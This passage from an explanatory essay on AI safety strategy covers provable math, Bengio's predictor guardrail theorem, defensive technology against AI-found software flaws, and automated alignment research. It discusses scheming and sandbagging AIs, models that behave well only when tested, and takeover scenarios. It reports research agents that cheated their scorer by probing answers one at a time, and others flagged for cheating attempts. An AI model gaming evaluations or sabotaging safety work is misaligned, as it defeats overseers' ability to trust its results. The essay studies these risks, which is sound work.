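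The same entry lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an achievement that would not be pivotal. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, and the computer checked every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to get through it. The day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, following several independent checks.

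Mathematicians had failed to settle this question since 1859, and they can now accept the answer without trusting Claude or reading the whole proof. This is strong evidence against a broad version of item 30, in which people can check only an AI weaker than they are. They can check a much stronger AI's answer if the question has an exact statement and a machine can follow every step. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's narrower point about actions, because the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on what happens after publication.

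Arbital was also right that the proof would not be pivotal. Afterward, every AI developer still had the same chips, staff and freedom to build something dangerous. The proof may even have encouraged some of them by showing how much the newest models can do.

The answer came from Claude, a general-purpose system that can also work as an agent, rather than from anything like a provability oracle. Alpöge worked closely with Claude. The kernel checks the proof but not the system that found it, so a developer could get reliable theorems from an AI that would be dangerous in any other role.

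A theorem would help against rivals only if it were about something that matters in a conflict with them. It might prove that a piece of software has no flaw of a certain kind, which would protect users without requiring attackers to agree to anything. Or it might prove that a certain way of building AI is safe. That could persuade developers who want safety and can afford the method, but a holdout could ignore the theorem.

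### A theorem about the predictor

When people can't check an answer, they need some other reason to believe it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues try to provide one for the Scientist AI's answers by proving a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

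The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside computer. They place the predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the event's probability too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail still raises the log-odds of the event by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the harm of its answers, usually many times and in a coordinated way.

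The theorem groups all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when chance alone has set the system's internal numbers. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

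P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

For example, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If *C* were also a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is no limit because no probability can exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm needs so many matching errors. In their example, the system is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that is slowly harming 100 users. To let this continue, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10^-20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one underlying error could cause all 10,000. For example, a predictor that wrongly treated a patient's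 dependence on a chatbot as harmless might approve every message. *R* could therefore be far larger than the example suggests.

They expect *C* to be small because training does not reward predictors for steering the world. Training could still accidentally favour predictors that steer the world if some quality it does reward, such as fitting the data well, tended to go together with danger.

Several assumptions remain:

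- Researchers can't calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. They could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training losses, but a failure to find any would not prove it.
- An ideal predictor must itself be safe behind the guardrail. This could fail if many answers with a small risk added up to a large one. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the effects simply added up, the odds of a catastrophe would rise about 22,000-fold, for instance from one in a million to about one in 45.
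- The training data must contain enough information to recognise the danger, and nobody may have chosen the data or the system's starting assumptions in order to push it towards harm.

The proof is only a few lines long and easy to check. Nearly all the doubt is about whether a real system would meet the conditions, which no proof checker can determine.

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, malicious users, agents that somebody builds around the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact. In the example of the foreign laboratory, it would give the officials some reason to think that the predictor had not inflated the 90% figure to start a war, but they could still bomb the data centre because of that figure.

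Bengio intends to go beyond systems that only answer questions. In the interview with Wiblin, he said that companies want agents, and that he believes a modified form of training can turn the predictor into an agent with the same kind of mathematical guarantee. According to LawZero, its researchers are now working on this. If they succeed, the limits of answers alone will matter less, but the safety of the whole system will depend on a further argument that is not in the 2026 paper.

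### When answers come too late

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask why anybody would build a superintelligent agent. They concede that a safe one "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system". Hostile people might turn a question-answering system into a dangerous agent, or a superintelligence that nobody controls might become a weapon in a conflict between countries. They write that regulations and treaties would make these outcomes less likely but could not rule them out.

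Speed is one reason answers might not be enough. Suppose a rogue AI needs ten minutes to find and exploit a new weakness in a power grid, while engineers need two days to read, test and install a proposed repair. Even if a predictor gave them the perfect repair immediately, they would install it too late. If they had asked about the weakness a month earlier, they could have repaired it before the attack. Answers can give people a lot of protection when they know roughly what to defend and have time to prepare. They are more likely to need an agent when the attacker keeps inventing methods that nobody foresaw.

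If researchers used the Scientist AI to work out how to design a safe superintelligent agent, it would have no aims of its own to build in, whereas an untrusted agent might. But they might find that no such agent is possible. Humanity would then have to rely on preventing rogue systems and on defences it had already built.

If the agent is possible, somebody has to control it, and an AI able to defeat any rogue superintelligence would also give its owners the overwhelming power that Christiano objects to. Making the AI honest does not prevent its owners from misusing it. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a dangerous concentration of power is probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control.

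## Defensive technology

An agent able to defeat any rogue AI would make its owners dangerously powerful, which is a reason to look for protection that gives nobody such power. Supporters of defensive technology want to make computers, buildings and public debate so hard to attack that a dangerous AI could not win, whoever built it. Nobody would have to win reckless developers' agreement or destroy their hardware. Critch's AI immune system relies partly on this idea.

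### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to the d/acc research group, which studies the idea, he was responding to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster technological progress. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that society speeds up some technologies more than others, in this case the ones that protect people. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), an update of the proposal, covers four kinds of defence:

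- Physical defence keeps people safe and supplied. Solar panels and batteries, for example, can keep a town running when the grid fails.
- Biological defence includes air filters, quick tests for infection and vaccines that any modern hospital could make.
- Cyber defence makes computers harder to break into.
- Information defence helps people resist manipulation, for instance with a personal AI that checks messages for scams and false rumours.

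The last three match the ways Buterin thinks an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. He wants defences that work even if the people or AIs in charge are bad. An air filter, for example, removes a virus no matter who released it, and gives its owner no power over anyone else.

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt testing and quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, that number falls to about 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. But if too few buildings install filters and cleaner air cuts the spread only by a factor of 2, each person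 infects about 1.7 others and the outbreak grows. The defence therefore depends on widespread installation as well as good inventions.

Buterin adds that an imperfect defence can still help, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing.

The objection he finds most compelling is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody can build all this soon enough. He suggests two ways to gain time. Courts could make users of AI pay for the damage it causes. They could perhaps also hold the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, large AI computers could contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. By withholding approval, those bodies could cut the world's computing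 power by 90–99% for a year or two.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers in about five years. The second measure also requires governments to agree, so his plan does not avoid politics if AI advances quickly.

### Having AI build the defences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hopes AI itself will do much of the safety work. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, people use AI they can already control to improve safety, which lets them safely use the next, more capable generation. He wants the second loop to outpace the first or restrain it. He would use AI for alignment research, and also to secure software, watch for rogue AIs, detect manipulation and develop countermeasures to biological weapons.

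Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not to disempower humanity. This is close to the range between *P* and *D* that Shah and Yudkowsky argued about. Defences can widen the sweet spot. Suppose a model could take over the world today by breaking into millions of computers. Once people had secured those computers, they could use the same model for other safety work at much less risk. The model would not be passively safe, because the defences would have to keep working. But the defences could be valuable in this way without being pivotal themselves.

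Carlsmith lists three main objections to his own strategy. People may be unable to tell whether the AI's safety work is good, a power-seeking AI may sabotage the work, and an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. The last problem is especially clear in computer security, where finding flaws to repair takes the same skill as finding flaws to exploit. Carlsmith isn't sure that there is a sweet spot where AI can help but can't take over, or that AI would stay in it for long.

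Like Christiano, he doubts that one act has to save the world. He calls the alternative a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", which is close to Critch's pivotal process. But these small improvements can interfere with other plans. As Carlsmith notes, some proposals for deterring a race rely on countries being able to sabotage one another's AI projects by cyberattack. Better security would protect even a reckless project from such attacks.

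### When a defence is pivotal

The offence-defence balance is whether it is easier to attack or to defend in a given situation. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* gives the example of a medieval castle, which took many more people to capture than to hold. One way to measure the balance is by how much a defender must spend to cancel out each extra dollar an attacker spends. If the amount is 50 cents, the situation favours defence, and if it is ten dollars, it favours attack.

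Measuring the balance from history is harder. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in war are a poor guide because strong defences can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense defense balance* calls the belief in a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. This matters for AI, which could favour people who defend software but also people who design pathogens. An average of the two would not show whether humanity was safe.

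An attacker can choose the easiest route. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post from July 2025, points out that a rogue AI needs to win in only one field, as long as that win is enough for a takeover, and that it can break laws which defenders must obey. The post recommends "Swiss cheese" defence, which combines several imperfect layers with different weaknesses, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets through every layer.

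Suppose three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks. Together they stop 99.2%. But if twenty rogue AIs each attack once, there is only an 85% chance that the layers stop them all. If another route has just one such layer, the attackers will use that route, and each will have a 20% chance of getting through.

A pivotal defence must cover every route to catastrophe, be in place before a dangerous AI attacks, and improve as attackers become more capable and more numerous. A program that halved the number of successful bank frauds would be very useful but would meet none of these conditions.

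### Finding flaws in software

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defence. If only an attacker had a superhuman tool for finding flaws, the attacker would do great damage, but once developers had the same tool, they could run it on every program before release and leave attackers little to find. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very capable security experts.

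The world runs on old software, though, so defenders first have to repair it. They must find each flaw, test the repair or prove it correct, publish it and get it installed. Events in 2026 provided evidence about every step.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had halved HAWK's effective key size in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The model worked mostly by itself, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of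 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but made it too inefficient to compete.

The result is stronger evidence of speed than of superhuman insight. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), one of the designers says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. Still, the model found the weakness at the best time, before anyone had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to repair any computers.

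In August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on about 70% of websites. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* (2026), OpenAI funded the audit through Patch the Planet, a programme that gives human security experts access to strong models. A consultant explained in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that a person decided where the model should look.

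In 2024, people had already identified some of the problems behind these PHP flaws but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). AI made that judgement out of date, but the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to reconsider it, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports that three teams found the flaws independently within about five weeks. If three groups of defenders could find them that quickly, attackers could too, so keeping the flaws secret would not have protected anyone for long.

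Finding flaws faster also leaves people with more claims to check. Researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it, but Claude's other main result, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, took the model a week to find and two people nearly a month to check. In The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a security engineer describes producing demonstrations of possible flaws in related software and leaving the maintainers of each program to decide whether each was a real security problem, an ordinary bug or a false alarm.

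### Testing or proving a repair

AI can also help test patches, which can fail to fix a flaw or break something else. The security company Wiz used AI models to test patches for the PHP flaws, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026).

But tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A small program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years to finish. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that a program behaves correctly on every input. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and then construct a machine-checkable proof that the code meets it.

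The proof may cover millions of lines of code, which used to make verification too expensive for most software. After Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, writing proofs looks like a much smaller obstacle, but three other limits remain.

The specification itself can be wrong, in the same way as a bad translation into Lean. Buterin expects complicated human intentions to remain a source of flaws even when AI can verify code. A bank can easily specify that only the account holder may move money, but it is harder to specify what happens when the holder is ill and a relative has authority over some of the accounts. He thinks this matters less for the software that keeps people alive, because its main requirement, that no outsider can take control, is easier to state.

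A proof that code is correct assumes that the chip running it carries out instructions as its makers describe. A fault or a hidden circuit can make that assumption false. Buterin wants manufacturers to make critical chips in a way that lets others verify them. This would take new factories and equipment as well as proofs.

People can also give access to the wrong person. In Denmark, somebody used a small company's legitimate access to the national population register to extract data on 8.8 million people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an anonymous hacker claimed to have logged in with a former employee's leaked password, though nobody has confirmed this. If the claim is true, the register's software could have worked as specified.

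### Publishing the repair

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Maintainers therefore try to keep a serious flaw secret until they can release a fix to everyone at once.

The plan for PHP failed at this step. According to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026), technical details leaked on 20 October 2026, and the PHP team released its fix on 21 October, a day early. Some attackers may have known even sooner, since Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon's decoy servers detected attempts four days before the announcement. The British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution.

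Calif had found the flaws more than two months before those first known attempts, which is the clearest result so far of giving defenders early access to strong models. Cloudflare, which filters internet traffic for many websites, used the lead and had protection running about nine hours before the announcement, The Vanguard USA reported. But most website owners could not use the lead, because telling them about the flaws would have told attackers too. The benefit is also hard to measure, because nobody knows when attackers would have found the flaws without the programme.

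### Getting it installed

A patch protects only the computers that have it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days* (2026) tracked 87,865 live websites that ran recent versions of PHP and still lacked the patch the day after its release.

| Who installs updates | Repaired after two days | Repaired after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company, for its customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
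| Each owner of a cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

These shares are minimums, because some servers install a repair without changing the version number they report. Websites running outdated versions of PHP did worse. Of 265,141 such sites, only 2.8% visibly moved to a repaired version within two weeks. A scan described in Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that about 29.6 million services worldwide still appeared vulnerable on 30 October. That is a high estimate, because some repairs don't show in the version number.

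IPinfo found that owners acted quickly when somebody else did the work, when a deadline would otherwise have broken their systems, or after an attack. For example, the share of US university web addresses with a certificate that Chrome was about to reject fell from 88% to 9% in a week. After attackers tampered with refrigeration in French supermarkets, owners disconnected control panels, which reduced the number that outsiders could reach from 1,324 to 131.

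Repairs to PHP were slow, but no disaster followed. Three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was exaggerated because the flaws were hard to exploit on real systems. But hackers took full control of 25 servers in four countries, according to Entrevue. A repair also does nothing about passwords already stolen. A more capable attacker might have found the same flaws much easier to exploit.

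The workload is also growing. In October and November 2026, the US database of software flaws added more than 17,000 entries a month, up from about 4,000 a month in 2025. If owners can install only a fixed number of patches each month, AI that finds flaws faster will leave more known flaws unpatched, and attackers can read about them.

Automatic updates would help most, but whoever controls an update can reach every machine that accepts it. On the day of the PHP repair, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a software package, that stole passwords from developers' computers. The fast-moving hosting companies control updates centrally, which is in tension with Buterin's wish for defences that don't concentrate power.

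### The case that defence will fail

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects disaster even if every developer can make its AI obedient. Herd thinks the first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, because the people who build them like power and because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. If AI advances fairly gradually, an early AGI won't be able to stop all other projects without great risk, perhaps of nuclear war. Self-improving AGIs will then spread to more and more owners, until one owner orders an AGI to take over.

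The owners would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could do better by attacking although all would do better if nobody attacked. They would play only once, because the winner would leave nobody able to retaliate. Herd worries that decent owners would hesitate and that the most ruthless would therefore attack first.

Herd thinks better network security would not solve this problem, because an AGI could hide, build its own factories and keep improving until it had a weapon that the defenders had not prepared for. Herd also cites Eli Tyre, who argues that the danger exists if even one cheap or easily hidden form of conflict favours the attacker or the more intelligent side. Attackers will look for that form, so it would not help much if most technologies favoured defence.

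The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes had already been about as pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). By Herd's account, Byrnes concentrates on AGIs that escape human control and attack soon, mainly by setting off a nuclear war, before society has strengthened its defences. Such an AGI would not need to invent or manufacture a weapon, because governments already have thousands of nuclear weapons. Air filters would be useless against these. Herd finds this scenario less likely because he expects the first AGIs to mostly obey, but in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* he called nuclear weapons the biggest risk.

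One reader noticed a tension in Herd's argument. A well-meaning developer could use the first attacker's ability to defeat everyone for a pivotal act, but if nobody can prevent new AIs from appearing, the first attacker can't secure a lasting victory either. Herd replied that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody, so good people would put it off and the worst person would take over instead. Another reader doubted that fields other than biology favour attackers so heavily.

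Buterin replies that pessimists tend to imagine one AI gaining enormous powers while everybody else's technology stands still. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. He accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He also assumes that the attacker doesn't control local authorities, can't immediately disable every defence by hacking, and hasn't persuaded people that they need no protection.

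Herd's argument is a good reason not to rely on defence forever, since each new owner of an AGI is another possible attacker and each new technology is another possible means of attack. The argument is less convincing about the near future, because a secret factory needs machinery, electricity and raw materials, which other people might notice. The longer an attack takes to prepare, the easier it is for them to discover.

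After discussing the problem with readers, Herd concluded that a few AGIs under different governments might coexist for a while. He hopes that the first people to control an AGI will then declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Defence would give them time, but they would still need a pivotal act or process to end the danger.

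### How much of the work consists of answers

A question-answering system could do much of the technical work of securing software. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain serious flaws. Engineers could ask for the probability that each function is flawed and examine the 100 rated highest. If those included 18 of the flawed functions, the engineers would find 90% of them by reading 1% of the program's functions. The system could then judge proposed repairs or help prove that a repair is correct.

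The four questions give different results for different steps:

| Step | Is knowledge missing? | Can people check the answer? | Who carries it out? | Does it work against holdouts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Yes | Usually, by a demonstration | Researchers and maintainers | Not until owners install a repair |
| Proving a repair | Yes | Yes, apart from the specification | Maintainers | Not until owners install it |
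| Publishing it | Rarely | There is usually no answer to check | Maintainers | No, and attackers can read it |
| Installing it | Sometimes, on old systems | Yes, by inspecting the machine | Hosting companies and millions of owners | Yes, on every machine that has it |

The last step, installing updates, is where software security could work against a reckless developer's AI without that developer's consent. Answers help least at this step, because an owner who has forgotten a server exists will not ask how to repair it. Somebody has to install the update or, where attacks come too fast for people, let an agent do it.

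## Automated alignment research

Defences against rogue AI mostly buy time, and somebody has to use that time to find out how to make stronger AI safe. A popular proposal is to give this research to AI as well. OpenAI adopted it as a goal in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a team there that wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team later collapsed. Leike now works at Anthropic and still considers this much easier than aligning an AI smarter than people, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

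Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives a reason to agree. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who can build the superintelligence can build the researcher first. If they can build only the researcher, it might still help them with the rest. It would do the work of Arbital's fifty uploaded experts without requiring brain scans.

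People could still supervise such a system. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before then, people can let the AI keep working, read its results as they appear, and intervene when something looks wrong.

### Whether the help arrives before the danger

The proposal would fail if AI became useful for alignment only when it was already lethal, as Yudkowsky's argument about weak pivotal acts suggests. Christiano disputes this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects AI to contribute in small ways, by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By then, he thinks, it can probably speed up alignment research greatly too. He also expects AI to improve itself through ordinary research and development, and to get better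 at this gradually, so he sees no threshold at which its abilities suddenly outpace alignment research.

Christiano concedes that faster research doesn't remove the problem, because AIs might fail to solve alignment just as people have. His argument is about timing. Suppose developers are five years from a dangerous system and alignment researchers are eight years from a solution. If AI doubles the speed of both, the dangerous system arrives after two and a half years and the solution after four, which is too late. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast while capabilities research only doubles, the solution takes two years and arrives first. So AI has to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, unless somebody slows capabilities research down.

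A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard anyone works on alignment. Capabilities research has fairly objective measures of success, such as revenue, and a company can recover from a failure and try again. For alignment, the commenter said, people have only their own fallible judgement to rely on, and one failure may be permanent.

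Capabilities research has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted human researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't easily check it.

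Alignment research would have had to go nearly twice as fast to keep pace. Nobody can tell whether it did, because METR's figure comes from benchmark scores and alignment has no comparable index. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

### How automation could fail

Alignment research involves several jobs. Carlsmith lists generating ideas, criticising them, finding informative experiments, running those experiments and interpreting the results. An AI could be excellent at one of these and poor at another. He thinks that how well people can tell good work from bad depends on the kind of research:

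- Some research has a number that should go up, such as a model's score on a mathematics test. Capabilities researchers do a lot of this.
- Ordinary science and mathematics need more judgement, but people have a good record of judging experiments and proofs.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, leaves people with little to do except think about it, and their record of reaching agreement is poor.

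Some alignment research is ordinary experimental science, such as testing whether a new training method makes a model lie less often. Other questions are partly conceptual because nobody can yet test the answer, such as whether a model that is honest today would stay honest once it is much smarter than its developers. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, the AIs could test whether people judge arguments more accurately when another AI points out the flaws. He isn't sure how far this can go, and he doubts that such critiques would let average online gig workers judge new research in string theory.

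*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest research agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, because many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. Suppose twenty studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors were independent, the chance that all twenty missed it would be about one in 100 trillion. If all twenty relied on the same test, it would be 20%. Copies of one AI are likely to make similar mistakes, so many studies by them may provide little more evidence than one.

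A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could do worse by sabotaging the research or holding back good ideas (known as sandbagging). Carlsmith sees three ways around this problem. Scheming may not arise in the AIs people want to use, or people may find a way to detect and prevent it. Otherwise they would have to get safe, expert work out of an AI working against them, which he considers quite scary.

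Carlsmith has no clever answer to the practical problems of automating alignment research. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train an AI on. A company might also build a good automated researcher and then give it too little computing power, or only three months before a competitor builds something dangerous. He therefore thinks that limits on AI capabilities remain extremely important. Even if no amount of work at the level of the best human experts would be enough to align superintelligence, the research could still produce evidence that people should not build it.

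### Choosing experiments without an agent

Bengio and colleagues think that a system can design good experiments without pursuing goals. Their Scientist AI would work with people in a cycle:

1. The system holds several theories that fit the data and gives each a probability.
2. For each experiment that people could run, it predicts the results under every theory and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty on average.
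3. People run the experiment with the largest expected reduction.
4. The system updates the probabilities, and the cycle starts again.

Statisticians measure this uncertainty in bits. If one theory has probability *q* and its only rival has probability 1 − *q*, the uncertainty is

H = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

The uncertainty between two theories is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. An experiment's expected information gain is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it.

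Suppose a new model has passed every honesty test so far. It may be honest, or it may behave honestly only when it recognises a test. The system gives each theory a 50% probability (a figure invented for this example), and the researchers can run only one more experiment. They could run another ordinary test or disguise a test as a real customer's request.

| Experiment | Chance of passing if the model is honest | Chance of passing if it behaves only in tests | Expected information gain |
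|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary test | 95% | 90% | 0.007 bits |
| A disguised test | 95% | 30% | 0.37 bits |

The disguised test is more than fifty times as informative as another ordinary test, because the two theories predict different results for it. If the model passes, the probability that it is honest rises from 50% to 76%. If it fails, the probability that it behaves well only in tests rises to 93%. Passing another ordinary test would raise the probability of honesty only to 51%.

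This method can't correct for a theory that is missing from the list, and nobody can check that the Scientist AI has thought of every relevant one. If the model recognises even disguised tests, it may pass them as often as an honest model would, and running a thousand more would mislead the researchers. The most informative experiment could also be dangerous. Putting the model in charge of a real power station, for example, would reveal a lot about how it behaves outside tests. The researchers would therefore also have to ask how likely each experiment was to cause harm.

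### What research agents can do now

Companies are using agents to automate research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from staff choosing different tasks to delegate, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

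Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they succeeded at 58% of analytical tasks, but often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

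AI agents have contributed fewer ideas. iXBT reports that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind their work on the two newest models, though some researchers who worked on the earliest stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning in September.

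Anthropic has tested agents on alignment problems that have a clear score, and there they propose successful ideas as well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People will face the same problem when they supervise AI cleverer than themselves. The score was

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result),

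where the best possible result is what the student achieves when it learns from the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and a properly taught student 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a full-sized Claude model, it made no measurable difference, perhaps because they had adapted it badly.

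The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues conclude that alignment research now needs good tests more than it needs ideas or people to carry them out. This is a problem because building environments for training and testing models is one of the things OpenAI's agents do worst, with a success rate of 29% according to iXBT.

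In a larger experiment in August 2026, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method and trained a model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of several tests, and took the geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average would have been 60%.

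The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favors the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a result, whereas each of the agents' scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

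Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is the most direct evidence so far that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one. But Anthropic didn't test whether such improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts from the main experiment.

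Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because fixes can be tested against a benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. This makes work on the problems relatively safe to automate, but it also makes them unrepresentative. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a benchmark. A scheming AI's most dangerous behaviour would probably be one of these faults.

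### A model that did worse on safety research

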